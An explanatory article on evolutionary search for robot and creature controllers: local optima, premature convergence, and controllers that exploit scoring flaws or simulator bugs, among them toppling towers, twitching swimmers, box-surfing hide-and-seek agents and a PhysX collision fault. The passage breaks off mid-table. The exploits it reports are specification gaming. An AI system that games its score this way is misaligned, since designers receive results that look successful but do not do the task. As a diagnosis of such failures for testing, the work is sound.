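# Why evolved controllers exploit simulators and get stuck: cases from virtual creatures, vehicles and speedruns, and their lessons for safety testing

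## Controllers, evolutionary search and the two ways it goes wrong

An evolutionary algorithm searches for solutions by selecting candidates according to their scores, copying them and varying the copies. For more than thirty years, researchers have used such algorithms to tune controllers, the programs or small neural networks that turn sensor readings into actions in a robot, a vehicle or a game character. Most of this tuning happens in a simulator, software that calculates how the machine and its surroundings would move. The controller with the best score often does not do the job its designer intended, sometimes because the search got stuck on a mediocre solution and sometimes because it found a way to score very well that has little to do with the job. Fixing one problem can make the other worse.

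### A robot, a simulator and a score

A small two-wheeled robot might start in the middle of a room, run for one minute, and be scored by the straight-line distance in metres between its start and end points. A formula that scores each candidate is called a fitness function. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) uses almost the same example, a legged robot whose score is how far it walks before it falls.

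The robot has a close counterpart in current research. Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, rebuilt the e-puck, a teaching robot about 7 cm across, inside a physics simulator. Those robots were scored on time spent on a patch of food rather than distance covered, but the method is the same. Each controller is a neural network with 1,768 parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how it responds. The network takes in 17 readings, most of them from distance and floor sensors, and outputs four numbers, two of which are the wheel speeds. The search treats each controller as a list of its 1,768 parameters.

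A simulator advances the physics in small jumps, and the length of one jump is the time step. Montes-Gonzalez set it at 1/120 of a second and checked the choice against steps half as long. The robot's top speed hardly differed (0.1255 metres a second against 0.1253), while the longer step cut the computing time for a one-minute run from 5.75 seconds to 3.08. At top speed the robot covers about 7.5 metres in a minute, so no controller in the running example can score more than that without exploiting the simulator.

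Building the model also revealed a flaw. The collision code put a margin of about 1 mm around the wheels, which made the robot 5% too fast until Montes-Gonzalez shrank the wheels to compensate. This would inflate a score based on distance, but the error is fairly harmless because every candidate gets roughly the same bonus and the ranking stays much the same. Flaws that only some behaviours trigger are dangerous, because selection then favours those behaviours.

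Many fitness functions have more terms than this one. *The Cost of Becoming* (2026), a study of simulated jointed robots with 34-parameter controllers, uses

F = 1.00D − 0.28E − 0.83I + 0.79R,

where D is displacement, E energy use, I instability and R recovery. The weights are judgements about what the designer would trade for what. Under this formula a controller that gains one unit of displacement at the cost of one extra unit of instability still comes out ahead, whether or not anybody would want that robot.

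### Two algorithms that need only a score

A genetic algorithm varies its candidates by mutation and, usually, by recombining parents. Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neuroevolution*, describe about as plain a version as one could write:

1. Fill a population with N random controllers.
2. Run each one and record its score.
3. Keep the T best as parents.
4. Pick a parent at random, copy it, and add noise to its parameters: θ′ = θ + σε. Here θ is the list of parameters, ε a list of random draws from a bell curve, and σ the size of the noise. Do this N − 1 times.
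5. Add the best controller so far, unchanged, as the Nth member, and go back to step 2.

Such and colleagues left out recombination for simplicity, but Montes-Gonzalez kept it. In a population of 48, the ten best pass unchanged into the next generation, and every other member of that generation mixes the parameters of two parents from the best 25, sometimes with added noise.

An evolution strategy perturbs a vector of numbers with random noise and moves it towards the better-scoring perturbations. In the version that Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, tested, the program holds one parameter vector θ. Each round it draws n noise vectors ε₁ to εₙ, runs the controllers θ + σεᵢ, collects their scores Fᵢ, and updates

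θ ← θ + α · (1/(nσ)) · Σ Fᵢεᵢ,

where α sets the size of the move. With one parameter the arithmetic is easy to follow. Say θ is 0.50 and σ is 0.1, and the program tries noise of +1 and −1, that is, values of 0.60 and 0.40. The robot travels 3.2 metres with the higher value and 2.8 with the lower. The sum is 3.2 − 2.8 = 0.4; dividing by nσ = 0.2 gives 2; with α = 0.01, θ moves to 0.52. Then the next round begins.

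The only thing either algorithm takes from the simulator is the score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Versus Evolution Strategies* (2021), a survey, notes that an evolution strategy needs no formal model of the task and no differentiable or even continuous objective, just a value for each candidate. (Such and colleagues do class evolution strategies as gradient-based, since the update estimates a slope from samples. But nobody has to work out a derivative of the simulator, which for a robot bumping into walls may not exist.)

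This means the methods need little computing time, and small controllers reduce it further. Montes-Gonzalez ran 48 candidates for 150 generations, with six one-minute episodes per candidate, for a total of 43,200 episodes. Simulating them took about six hours on a Mac mini, compared with the thirty days of continuous running they would have taken on the physical robots.

An evolutionary algorithm selects controllers only by their scores, so it cannot distinguish a robot that drove 7.5 metres from one that a fault in the simulator's physics moved the same distance.

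### Peaks, basins and valleys

Biologists and engineers both use the fitness landscape, a picture Sewall Wright introduced in 1932. Every possible controller is a point on a map, similar controllers lie close together, and the height of the ground is the score. A search that keeps small improvements moves uphill until it reaches a local optimum, a controller that no small change improves, although better ones exist elsewhere. A peak's basin is the set of starting points from which an uphill path ends at that peak.

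The running example can show all of this with a controller that sets only one parameter, the heading, after which the robot drives straight until it touches a wall. The room is a square with two-metre sides. In the middle of one wall is a doorway onto a long empty corridor, and the headings that pass through it span 18 degrees. A robot that goes through the door can score the full 7.5 metres. A robot that misses it does best by driving into a corner, 1.41 metres away, because any small turn from there points it at a nearer part of the wall. The wall beside the door is only about one metre away, so on both sides of the door the score rises as the heading turns away from it. Only the headings that already go through the door are in its basin, and they make up 18/360, or 5%, of the space.

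A designer can reduce this risk by starting the search from several random headings, but it may take many starts. Each start misses the basin with probability 0.95, so 20 independent starts have a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of all missing it. The designer would need 59 starts to bring that risk below 5%. If the basin covered 0.1% of the space instead, 20 starts would all miss it 98% of the time.

Mutation offers another way across. The doorway begins 36 degrees away from the nearer corners. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 degrees makes that jump about once in 6,000 tries, and noise of 20 degrees makes it about once in 30. But in a network with 1,768 parameters, noise large enough to move a controller off a poor peak will also ruin most of the good controllers it is applied to.

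A search can be drawn to a large basin even when the designer has never thought of the solutions in it. Lehman and colleagues describe how Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. The textbook controller needs a delicate balance between the wheels and occupies a tiny part of the parameter space. Many of the evolved robots instead spun their way to the light, using controllers of a kind that occupies an extremely large part of the space. In this case the easy solution was also a good one, less prone to getting stuck in corners than the textbook design.

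Researchers usually don't know where the peaks of a real landscape are. To find them, Mertan and Cheney (2025), in *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential*, took all 1,305,840 workable soft robot bodies that fit in a three-by-three grid of cells and evolved a controller for each, scoring it on progress across flat ground. They then ran three evolutionary algorithms 100 times each to search for body and controller together. The algorithms found a near-optimal robot in 17, 22 and 13 runs, even though "near-optimal" was generously defined as the top 30% of the range of scores. The most successful was a quality-diversity search, which keeps the best candidate of each of many types instead of one overall winner. In 38 of its 100 runs, changing a single cell of the final body could have produced a better one.

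The search didn't take that one step because the controller had adapted to the old body. The score drops when the controller is put in a new body, so selection discards that body before the controller has had time to adjust. Searching over body and controller together therefore creates a valley of low scores between the two bodies. Mertan and Cheney confirmed this by letting an algorithm search over bodies alone, with each body's estimated best score supplied in advance. It consistently reached near-optimal bodies on a smaller budget.

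Evolution can sometimes cross fitness valleys. Lehman and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Richard Lenski's team evolved small self-copying programs. In about half of the populations, some programs became able to tell whether two 32-bit numbers were equal. In several of those populations, the successful programs' ancestors had harmful mutations, two of which cut fitness by half.

### When better search makes things worse

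A more powerful search would have helped in all of these cases, but it would not help if the simulated room had a fault. Suppose the collision code throws the robot 40 metres whenever it hits the wall opposite the door within half a degree of a right angle. Using this fault to score well is a simulator exploit, a behaviour that scores well only because the simulator departs from the system it represents. The exploit is the global optimum, the highest point on the whole landscape, rather than a local optimum below the intended solution. It is therefore the right answer by the score, which is the only standard the algorithm has.

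The faulty headings cover one degree in 360. A search with 20 random starts has about a 5% chance of hitting them and a 64% chance of finding the door, so the most likely result is a robot that does what the designer wanted. A search with 1,000 starts is almost certain to find the door, but it also has a 94% chance of finding the fault. If it does, it will discard the door, because the fault scores 40 and the door only 7.5. With fifty times the computing power, the designer is much more likely to get a useless robot.

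So a poor result calls for a diagnosis before anybody buys more computing time, and the trouble can come from three places.

The score may reward the wrong behaviour, in which case the designer has to rewrite it. If the designer had measured the length of the robot's path instead of the distance between its two end points, a robot that drove in small circles for a minute would have scored the full 7.5 metres, even in a flawless simulator. The tall creatures of 1994 that toppled over instead of walking are another example.

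The simulator may be wrong, as with the faulty wall, in which case somebody has to fix its physics. Even without outright exploits, a controller built in simulation can perform worse when it runs on physical hardware, a loss known as the reality gap.

The search may also get stuck when the score and the simulator are both fine, because it cannot cross a valley of low scores. More starting points, different noise or a different selection rule may help. The hard cases involve deceptive fitness, where the score leads the search away from the solution it is meant to reward, as the slopes beside the door do.

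An exploit is obvious when the score is physically impossible for the machine, such as 40 metres. But the circling robot's score is within the 7.5-metre limit and looks plausible, so somebody has to watch the robot drive to notice the exploit.

A wrong score and a wrong simulator can be hard to tell apart. In another case collected by Lehman and colleagues, William Punch used evolution to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, with a well-tested energy model from physicists as the fitness function. The winning arrangement had all the atoms at the same point in space. Lehman and colleagues classify this as misspecified fitness, but it could equally be called a fault in the physics, since the physical model was itself the fitness function. For the person fixing the problem, the label matters much less than whether the fault lies in what the search was optimizing or in how it searched.

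Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, describes the general problem with scores. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A score tracks a goal well enough across ordinary candidates, but strong selection favours candidates that score well without meeting the goal.

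A controller's score can differ from its true performance through chance alone. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, point out that selection on an imperfect measure always selects partly for its noise. Suppose 48 controllers are equally good, and chance moves their scores by a standard deviation of 10 cm. The top scorer will on average score about 22 cm above its true performance. Montes-Gonzalez allowed for this by choosing each run's champion on 12 episodes that had not been used in the evolution, then testing it on 100 new ones. New episodes correct for luck but not for the faulty wall, which is present in every episode.

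### Where the stories come from

Much of the evidence on exploits comes from the 2018 collection. Its organisers sent a call for anecdotes to the digital evolution community's mailing lists, received 90 submissions, and chose 32 as a "greatest hits" set. The researchers involved told the stories first-hand and became co-authors, so the collection is a good source on what happened and how each exploit worked.

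The collection is a poor source on how often such things happen. Contributors sent in what had surprised them, the organisers chose the best submissions, and nobody counted the experiments that went as planned. Lehman and colleagues still conclude that the number and variety of the stories suggest surprise is common. They may well be right, and they note an opposite bias, that papers by convention omit the failures that came before the final, successful experiment. But 32 stories from an unknown number of experiments don't give a rate, and they leave a survey of practitioners to future work. Mertan and Cheney's 17, 22 and 13 runs out of 100 are rates, but only for stuck search on a single task.

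## Simulated creatures that draw energy from physics errors

Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures for computer animation in 1994, and his experiments supply some of the best-known stories in the 2018 collection. On land, a flaw in the scoring let his creatures score well by falling over, which real physics allows. In the swimming and jumping trials, they got energy from errors in the simulator.

### Bodies and controllers that evolve together

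A Sims creature consists of rigid rectangular blocks connected by joints, and a small graph describes its structure. Each node gives a block's size, the type of joint that holds it and the neurons inside it, and each connection sets where the next block attaches. A connection can loop back to its own node to repeat the block, so a small graph can produce a long, snakelike body.

Sensors in the blocks measure joint angles, contact and, in some experiments, the direction of a light. The neurons are more varied than those of an ordinary neural network. Some add or multiply their inputs, some take the sine of an input, and some oscillate without any input. The neurons' outputs act as forces at the joints, up to a limit that grows with the cross-section of the blocks. Because one graph holds both the body and the controller, mutation and recombination change the two together, and Sims did not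 have to design either.

He typically used a population of 300. The best fifth survived each generation, and their offspring filled the other 240 places, with the fittest parents producing the most. About 40% of the offspring came from mutation alone, and the rest combined the graphs of two parents. A run lasted 50 to 100 generations, and 100 generations took about three hours on a parallel computer with 32 processors.

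Lehman and colleagues report that the fitness function on land was a creature's average ground speed over a life of ten simulated seconds. A run of 100 generations held up to 30,000 trials, or about 83 hours of simulated movement, which left a lot of time for a creature to stumble on a flaw in the simulator.

### Towers that fall over

Sims hoped the creatures would evolve limbs or snake-like movement, but they became tall and rigid and picked up speed by toppling. Some also somersaulted, which carried them farther.

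Towers did so well because a uniform tower that tips over about its base moves its centre of mass sideways by half its height. A 10-metre tower therefore moves 5 metres, an average of 0.5 metres a second over ten seconds, with no controller. A 20-metre tower scores twice as much. Every small increase in height raises the score, so a series of small improvements can lead from almost any upright body to a very tall one.

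Walking is harder to evolve at first, because a creature needs some repeated movement before it gets anywhere. In *A virtual creatures model for studies in artificial evolution*, Miconi and Channon replicated Sims's work with simpler neurons. No creature in their early populations oscillates, and each one stops moving once its joints reach their limits, so a falling tower easily beats them.

Sims's tall creatures scored by falling over, as a real tower would, so the physics was not at fault. A tall body started its trial with potential energy, and the score counted the resulting movement as locomotion. A more accurate simulator would have produced the same towers, so Sims changed the measurement. Before each trial, he ran the simulation without friction or joint forces until the creature's centre of mass stopped sinking, and then he started scoring.

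Miconi and Channon used a cruder fix. Their trials lasted 10,000 steps of 0.01 seconds, and they ignored the first eighth (12.5 seconds), by which time any creature that was going to fall had presumably fallen. Only one of their 15 runs produced nothing of interest, although another was still clearly below the rest when it ended.

Such repairs can take many rounds. *Genetic Robots* (2006) is a hobby programmer's account of evolving two-dimensional robots made of masses and springs. The programmer first scored robots on how well they crossed a room, and a tall stick won by falling over. The programmer then rewarded robots for touching one wall and then the other, and got a very wide robot that hit both walls as it collapsed. Finally, the programmer removed the walls and scored robots on distance. A pogo stick won, and it kept winning whatever the programmer tried.

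The pogo stick depended on a bug. The program left mass out of the force of gravity, so the heavy top of the stick fell more slowly than the light bottom. The programmer found this only after seeing a robot spin as it fell, which uniform gravity cannot cause. Correcting the bug made the pogo stick unstable, but in one later set-up it still won by falling in the right direction, because the score was also faulty. Walking robots finally appeared when the programmer stopped scoring the early part of each run, up to half of the distance.

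The problem also occurs in water. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* describes how Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system in 1999 and 2000 on ordinary PCs with a commercial physics engine, the part of a simulator that computes motion and contact. When they scored swimmers on distance, many runs settled on creatures that gave one push and then drifted to a halt. These creatures beat nearly everything else in the first generations, and few mutations led from a single push to a repeated one. Taylor and Massey found that giving extra weight to speed in the last phase of a trial, as Sims had done, helped somewhat, but the population still got stuck fairly often.

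Other creatures in their runs started folded up and then unfolded in one direction, which shifted the centre of mass without any swimming. As one alternative, they scored each creature by how far its least-moving part had travelled. A creature gains little from unfolding under that score, because the part it unfolds from hardly moves.

### Jumpers that turn upside down

Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work with a different simulator, wanted to evolve creatures that jumped as high as possible. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but a few produced tall, static towers, whose centre of gravity was high without any movement.

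Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had been closest to the ground at the start, so that a tower could not score by standing still. Some of the winners were again extremely tall, and they scored almost ten times better than before. When he watched them, he saw that they were falling over instead of jumping. The body was a long thin pole with a few large blocks at the top. It kicked its foot off the ground, fell head first, and swung the foot into the air as it turned over. The foot had been the lowest block at the start, so its height was the score.

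Lehman and colleagues give no third version of Krcah's score, but Sims had already used one that would have stopped the poles from scoring well. He measured the height of whichever part was lowest at each moment and took the maximum. A pole that turns over gains almost nothing, since its head is near the ground when its foot is high. Sims's formula and Krcah's second one are worded almost the same, and they agree on any creature that stays upright.

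Walking benchmarks often exclude fallen bodies by ending the trial when the robot's torso drops below a set height. In *AI Finds A Way*, a sequel to the 2018 collection, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe what happened when Batra and colleagues removed this rule for a simulated humanoid. The team was searching for as many different gaits as possible, sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. A gait in which neither foot touched the ground seemed impossible. The humanoid fell over and slid along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet barely touching the ground. The height rule had hidden this gait, and a fitness function that rewards only speed does not penalize sliding instead of walking.

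### How twitching creates energy

When Sims evolved swimmers, some of them swam at unrealistic speeds by quickly twitching small body parts. Lehman and colleagues trace this to the explicit Euler method, which the simulator first used to calculate motion. The method worked well for ordinary movement but built up errors in fast movement.

A mass on a frictionless spring shows where the energy comes from. Let x be its position, v its velocity and w its angular frequency, which is 2π times the number of swings per second. The Euler method takes the values at the start of a time step of length h and assumes that the velocity and the force stay the same until the end of it:

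new x = x + hv

new v = v − hw²x

The real velocity and force change during the step, so the method always overshoots. Per unit of mass, the energy is ½(v² + w²x²). Putting in the new values gives

(v − hw²x)² + w²(x + hv)² = (1 + h²w²)(v² + w²x²),

because the cross terms cancel. So each step multiplies the energy by 1 + h²w². The factor is above 1 at every point of the swing, which means that the errors never average out.

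Each simulated second contains 1/h steps, so the energy grows by a factor of roughly e^(hw²) per second. The table gives the exact factors for two values of h.

| Angular frequency w | Swings per second | Energy growth in 1 s, h = 0.01 s | Energy growth in 1 s, h = 0.001 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 1.01 | 1.001 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.28 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 1.11 |
| 30 | 4.8 | 5,500 | 2.5 |

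A slow swing gains 1% in energy each second, too little to notice. A swing with ten times the frequency nearly triples its energy every second, so its energy would grow about 21,000-fold over a ten-second trial.

The calculation also explains why the body parts were small. A spring of stiffness k moves a mass m at angular frequency √(k/m), so a part with a hundredth of the mass on the same spring oscillates ten times as fast, which is enough to move it from the first row of the table to the third.

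Water drag probably hid the fault in typical motion. Suppose drag slows the mass with a force of 2γv per unit of mass. The average factor per step then becomes 1 − 2γh + h²w², and the motion gains energy only if hw² is greater than 2γ. If 2γ = 1, drag removes about 63% of the energy in a second. With h = 0.01 seconds, the motion then loses energy, as it should, unless w is above 10. A designer who tests the simulator with slow paddling sees nothing wrong, but selection for speed pushes the population towards the frequencies at which the simulator fails.

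Sims's creatures were more complicated than a mass on a spring, and Lehman and colleagues don't give the time step he first used. But his published simulator used springs to push a joint back when it bent past its limit and to hold bodies apart in slow collisions, so a small part rattling against its joint limit is close to the case in the calculation.

The cheapest cure is to change the order of the two updates. The semi-implicit Euler method computes the new velocity first and then uses that new velocity to move the mass:

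new v = v − hw²x

new x = x + h · (new v)

This needs no extra computation. The method keeps the quantity v² + w²x² − hw²xv exactly constant, so the energy wobbles around a fixed value and does not grow, as long as hw is below 2. With h = 0.01 and w = 10, the wobble is about 5% either way.

Sims's published system used the Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg method, which evaluates the forces several times in each step, estimates the error, and shortens the step when the error is large. With this method, a creature that twitches violently slows the simulation but gains very little energy.

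Engineers can also limit how often a controller acts. *Investigating Premature Convergence in Co-optimization of Morphology and Control* (2024) uses Evolution Gym, an open-source simulator that models soft robots as networks of masses and springs. To limit fast movements that could make the simulation unstable, the controller acts only on every fifth time step and holds its last command in between.

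*The Open Ant* (2026) describes an exploit similar to the twitching swimmer's, but with different software and a different kind of training. The paper presents an open-source walking robot with a model in MuJoCo, a physics engine common in robotics research. The team trained controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Some early controllers jittered the robot's feet rapidly, which slid it forward and earned high rewards in the simulator but not on the physical robot.

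The cause there was the contact between foot and floor. The team changed two MuJoCo parameters that set the softness and damping of contacts. To test the fix, they sent rapid commands to the motors and watched whether the simulated robot still drifted along the ground. This test needs no trained controller, so a designer can run it before starting a search.

### Collisions that give back too much

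Sims's jumping trials exposed a fault in the code that detects and resolves collisions. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its own parts together in a certain way, the error threw it into the air. Lehman and colleagues compare these creatures to impossibly strong grasshoppers. Other creatures evolved paddles and moved by hitting themselves with them.

None of this could work in correct physics, because when one part of a body hits another, the two parts receive equal and opposite pushes, which leave the motion of the centre of mass unchanged. If the simulator makes one push slightly larger than the other, the difference moves the whole creature, and the creature can repeat the blow as often as its joints allow. After Sims patched these exploits, his creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

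Contact with the ground can create energy even without a bug of that sort, because the simulator checks for contact only once per time step. Suppose a body part reaches the floor at speed u just as a step begins. By the next check it is a distance hu below the surface. Many simulators push it out with a stiff spring, which now holds energy ½k(hu)², although the part lost no kinetic energy compressing it. The ratio of this added energy to the part's kinetic energy, ½mu², is h²k/m. That equals h²w², the same term as in the Euler calculation, and doubling the time step quadruples it. The semi-implicit method does not fully remove this error, since a contact can still gain or lose energy depending on where in a step it begins and ends.

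Nick Cheney and colleagues encountered this problem when they evolved soft robots made of flexible cells. To save computing time, their simulator set its time step by a rule of thumb that treated robots with more cells as less stable and gave them shorter steps. The rule was sensible for robots that a person might design, but evolution produced robots with only a few cells and therefore long time steps. Their lowest cells sank into the floor between checks, the simulator pushed them out, and the robots vibrated quickly across the ground.

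The team made three changes: more damping on contact with the ground, a larger minimum body size, and a new calculation of the time step that reduced how far cells could sink in. Damping removes energy, and the other two changes reduce how much the errors add. The old time-step rule was weak because it made the accuracy of the physics depend on a property of the candidate that selection could change. Sims's later method also varied the time step from creature to creature, but it based the step on measured error, so a creature could not get a coarser simulation by moving in a way that needed a finer one.

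Taylor and Massey had a more severe version of the same problem. They ran their physics engine with a time step of 0.05 seconds, and although they limited the forces at the joints, some creatures still evolved movements too violent for the engine to simulate accurately. Numerical errors built up until the creature's parts flew off in random directions. A shorter time step would have made this rarer but slowed every trial, so they kept the step and stopped any trial in which the engine gave too many warnings or the speeds became too high. They also tried other engines and concluded that all had some weak spot, which an evolutionary algorithm would almost inevitably find.

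Physics engines have improved a great deal since then, but their errors can still launch objects. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recorded every physics step while robot controllers attempted standard benchmark tasks. In one trial, a simulated robot put a can into a basket and let go. The can's speed then jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres a second in a single step, with no part of the robot touching it, and the benchmark counted the trial as a failure.

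They traced such jumps to PhysX, a widely used physics engine. In its distance calculation, the version in question treats triangles of up to about 1.7 square centimetres as having no area (the square of twice the area, with lengths in metres, is at most 2⁻²³). It therefore misjudges small pieces of a thin basket wall and calculates an overlap, typically about 21.5 mm, between objects that do not touch. The engine removes the whole overlap within one 4-millisecond step, which corresponds to a speed of about 5.4 metres a second.

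One controller failed 44 times on five container tasks, and 40 of those failures included such a throw. Zhou and colleagues also placed the can in the basket at 300 slightly different positions, without any robot. PhysX threw it out from 91% of them, a median of 1.55 metres. MuJoCo, which removes overlaps gradually, threw it out from 5% at its default setting and from 42% when they made its contacts respond faster.

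A much smaller area threshold, which a later version of PhysX uses, nearly removed the fault. In the benchmark's own scripted demonstrations of the can task, the number of trials with a throw fell from 18 to one. Capping the speed at which PhysX separates overlapping objects worked less well. A cap of 0.1 metres a second stopped all the throws in the 300-position test, but a cap of 1 metre a second still left 65%. When the team kept a cap on during whole trials, one controller's success rate on another basket task fell from 87.5% to 50%, evidently because the cap interfered with contacts that the task needs.

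Nobody evolved a controller to exploit this fault, and here it mostly counted against the robots. But an evolutionary algorithm that rewarded moving the can quickly would have favored controllers that triggered it. Such a search would need little luck to find the fault, because 91% of positions around one spot led to a throw.

Dharna and colleagues retell a case in which trained agents did exploit contact. Baker and colleagues (2020) had two teams play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, so that it went through the wall and the seekers could no longer use it. The seekers learned to climb onto a box and surf on it to the hiders' shelter. Surfing worked because an agent could apply a force to itself whether or not it stood on the ground. This was a modelling decision, not a numerical error, so a shorter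 time step would not have changed it.

The same problem occurred during development of NERO, a 2005 video game in which players train evolving robots. The robots learned to wiggle straight up walls by exploiting a little-known bug in the Torque game engine, and the developers had to close the loophole.

A simulator may also divide space or light into discrete steps, which a search can exploit in a similar way. *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (2026) describes a search for the best solar panel shapes, guided by a language model. The first designs scored extremely well, but some had unsupported tiers floating in the air, and others exploited the discrete steps of the optics calculation. The team repeatedly ran the search, inspected the best designs, and fixed the scoring or the simulator.

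### A normal curve and a flying robot

Inspecting the winners has to involve more than reading their scores. *EC surprising us again*, a post of 4 March 2026 from a laboratory at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, describes a student who was evolving soft robots in a simulator. As a first exercise, the student ran a standard genetic algorithm and sent the supervisor a graph of the best score in each generation. The scores started low, climbed, and levelled off at a higher value, as the supervisor would expect from a search that worked.

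The supervisor knew the task was tricky and asked for a video, which showed the best robot flying away. The search had found a bug in the simulated physics, so nobody could tell from the high score whether the robot was adapting to the task. The post does not identify the bug.

Nobody could have spotted the bug from the graph, because its shape depends on how the search progressed and very little on what the robot did. In most of Miconi and Channon's runs, the creatures really did learn to crawl and bounce, and the curves had the same shape. They stayed low for a long time, rose rapidly once some creature found a useful movement, and levelled off when little was left to improve. A population that finds a bug and gets better at exploiting it goes through the same three phases.

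## Evolved cars and other wheeled vehicles

A curve of best scores also levels off when the population is stuck, and anyone with a web browser can watch this happen in several hobby programs that evolve two-dimensional cars to roll over rough ground. The cars are simple enough to show why a whole population can stop at the same hill. Wheeled robots that have to steer also evolve strange ways of driving, some better than the ones their designers had in mind.

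### Cars without a driver

BoxCar2D inspired several of the other programs. UMSU's *The Double Hermeneutic of Boxcar2D* (2017), an article from a student union in Melbourne, describes it as a fairly simple program in Flash, an animation format that browsers used to run. The article's author first saw it in high school, as a demonstration of natural selection. According to the software directory AlternativeTo's entry *BoxCar 2D*, the program starts with 20 random shapes on wheels, runs each one to see how far it goes, and breeds the next generation from those that went furthest.

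HTML5 Genetic Cars is a later program that uses the same physics engine, Box2D, but is otherwise new code. Its genome has 15 numbers. Eight shape the body, one for each corner, and the other seven set the size, position and density of the two wheels and the density of the body. No gene affects the motor, and the cars don't steer because they are two-dimensional. They therefore have no controller, and the search can improve only the body and wheels.

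Each car is scored on how far it travels. White (2017), in *Ready to reach zero percent productivity?*, explains that each car runs until something stops it, and the aim is for the next generation to get further. FlowingData's *genetic algorithm car race thingy* (2024) also says that the algorithm optimizes travel distance.

The notes on *Cars alive*, a hosted copy of HTML5 Genetic Cars, explain the settings. The mutation rate is the chance that each gene changes when a new car is created, and the mutation size limits how much the gene can change. The number of elite clones is how many of the top cars the program copies into the next generation. The terrain gets more complex with distance, and the track stays the same even when the user restarts the whole population. Every generation therefore meets the same obstacles in the same order, and a car that could climb a late hill gets no credit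 for that ability if an earlier bump stops it.

### Why they all stop at the same hill

Users of the discussion site MetaFilter compared their results in *Genetic Algorithm 2D Car Thingy* (2013). One user's cars kept failing at a hill about 178 metres along the course. The user cut the elite clones from two to one and raised the mutation rate to 20%. The scores quickly fell, then climbed back towards 178 metres with cars that looked different, and the user had no idea what design could get over the hill. According to another comment, a car in generation 78 developed an arch that could clear peaks and went 193 metres on the default course, but no later car had an arch like that.

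Both reports are casual, and nobody repeated the runs. But a short calculation shows why a population might spend a long time at such a hill.

Suppose that crossing it takes two changes to the body, say a higher belly and a larger rear wheel. Each change has a probability of 0.05 in any one offspring, and each makes the car worse without the other. An offspring then has to get both at once, with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. With 20 offspring a generation, this happens about once in 20 generations on average, but there is a 37% chance that the pair has still not appeared after 20 generations and a 5% chance that it has not appeared after 60.

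When each change helps by itself, the wait is much shorter, about three generations on average. One of the two usually appears in the first generation, selection keeps it, and the other follows soon afterwards. A third change of the same kind adds about one more generation if each step helps. If only the full set of three helps, the average wait rises from 20 generations to 400.

| Changes needed | Average wait if each one helps alone | Average wait if only the full set helps |
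|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 generations | 20 generations |
| 3 | 4 generations | 400 generations |

A user who watches the best scores for 50 generations can't tell whether crossing a hill requires three simultaneous changes to the car or is impossible for any car.

The calculation assumes that selection removes every car with only one of the two changes. Less strict selection would shorten the wait. About two of the 20 offspring in each generation have exactly one of the changes. If each of those cars left one offspring before it died out, both changes would appear together about once in seven generations instead of once in 20. Cars that score slightly worse than the champion can therefore help the search in a way their scores don't measure.

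Strong selection can quickly reduce the variety in a population of evolved cars. If the better half of a population of 20 leaves two copies each, the descendants of one superior car can fill the whole population in five generations (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32). From then on, the cars differ only by recent mutations. Recombination stops helping too, because two nearly identical parents have nearly identical offspring. Researchers call it premature convergence when a population loses its variety before finding a good solution.

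Elite clones add to the pressure. They protect the best car from harmful mutations, but they also keep it available as a parent in every generation, so cars that might lead to different designs have to compete with it each time. *Cars alive* warns that the simulation is less deterministic than it should be, so even an unmutated copy of the best car may do worse when it runs again. A single bad run could then remove it from the elite, which may be how the car with the arch disappeared.

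Raising the mutation rate helps less than one would expect. About 46% of offspring inherit all 15 genes unchanged at a rate of 5%, compared with only 3.5% at 20%. The higher rate makes it 16 times as likely that two particular genes both change, but the other 13 also have to stay the same, or the car may no longer reach the hill. Offspring that meet both conditions are only 1.7 times as common at 20% as at 5%. This fits the MetaFilter user's account of scores falling sharply and then slowly returning to the same level.

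A later program, *Genetic Cars*, lets the user adjust the selection as well. One setting controls how strongly the choice of parents favours the best cars, and another sets the percentage of the population that survives unchanged. Lowering both keeps more variety but slows progress on easy ground. The program can also switch to a new road for the next generation, which stops the cars from adapting to one hill but makes scores harder to compare between generations. Quality-diversity search preserves variety more directly, since a car with an odd body competes only with others of its type. Some of these algorithms also reward new behaviour for its own sake.

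### Racing cars that bounce off the walls

How a controller drives a racing car depends heavily on what it can sense. *Evolving Controllers for Simulated Car Racing* (Togelius and Lucas, 2005) compared five types of controller on a simulated track. The car was a model of a toy radio-controlled car and had only nine possible commands, which combined forward, backward or no power with steering left, right or straight ahead.

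The fitness function measured how far along the track the car got in 500 time steps. Five aim points lay around the track, and the car scored one for each that it reached in the correct order, plus a fraction for progress towards the next, so a full lap was worth about five. For comparison, ten conference delegates each played the game several times with a keyboard. Their best scores averaged 11.86, a little over two laps, and the highest was 15.97.

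Each population had 100 controllers. In every generation the program deleted the worse half, replaced it with copies of the better half, and mutated all but the top two. Togelius and Lucas ran each experiment two ways. In one, the car always started from the same point, facing the same way. In the other, the starting point varied within a small area and the heading by up to 30 degrees either way, and the score was the average of three trials.

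Four of the five types never learned to race:

| Controller | What it receives | Score from the fixed start | Score from random starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of 500 commands | Nothing | About 2, often about 5 after 500 generations | Often below 2 |
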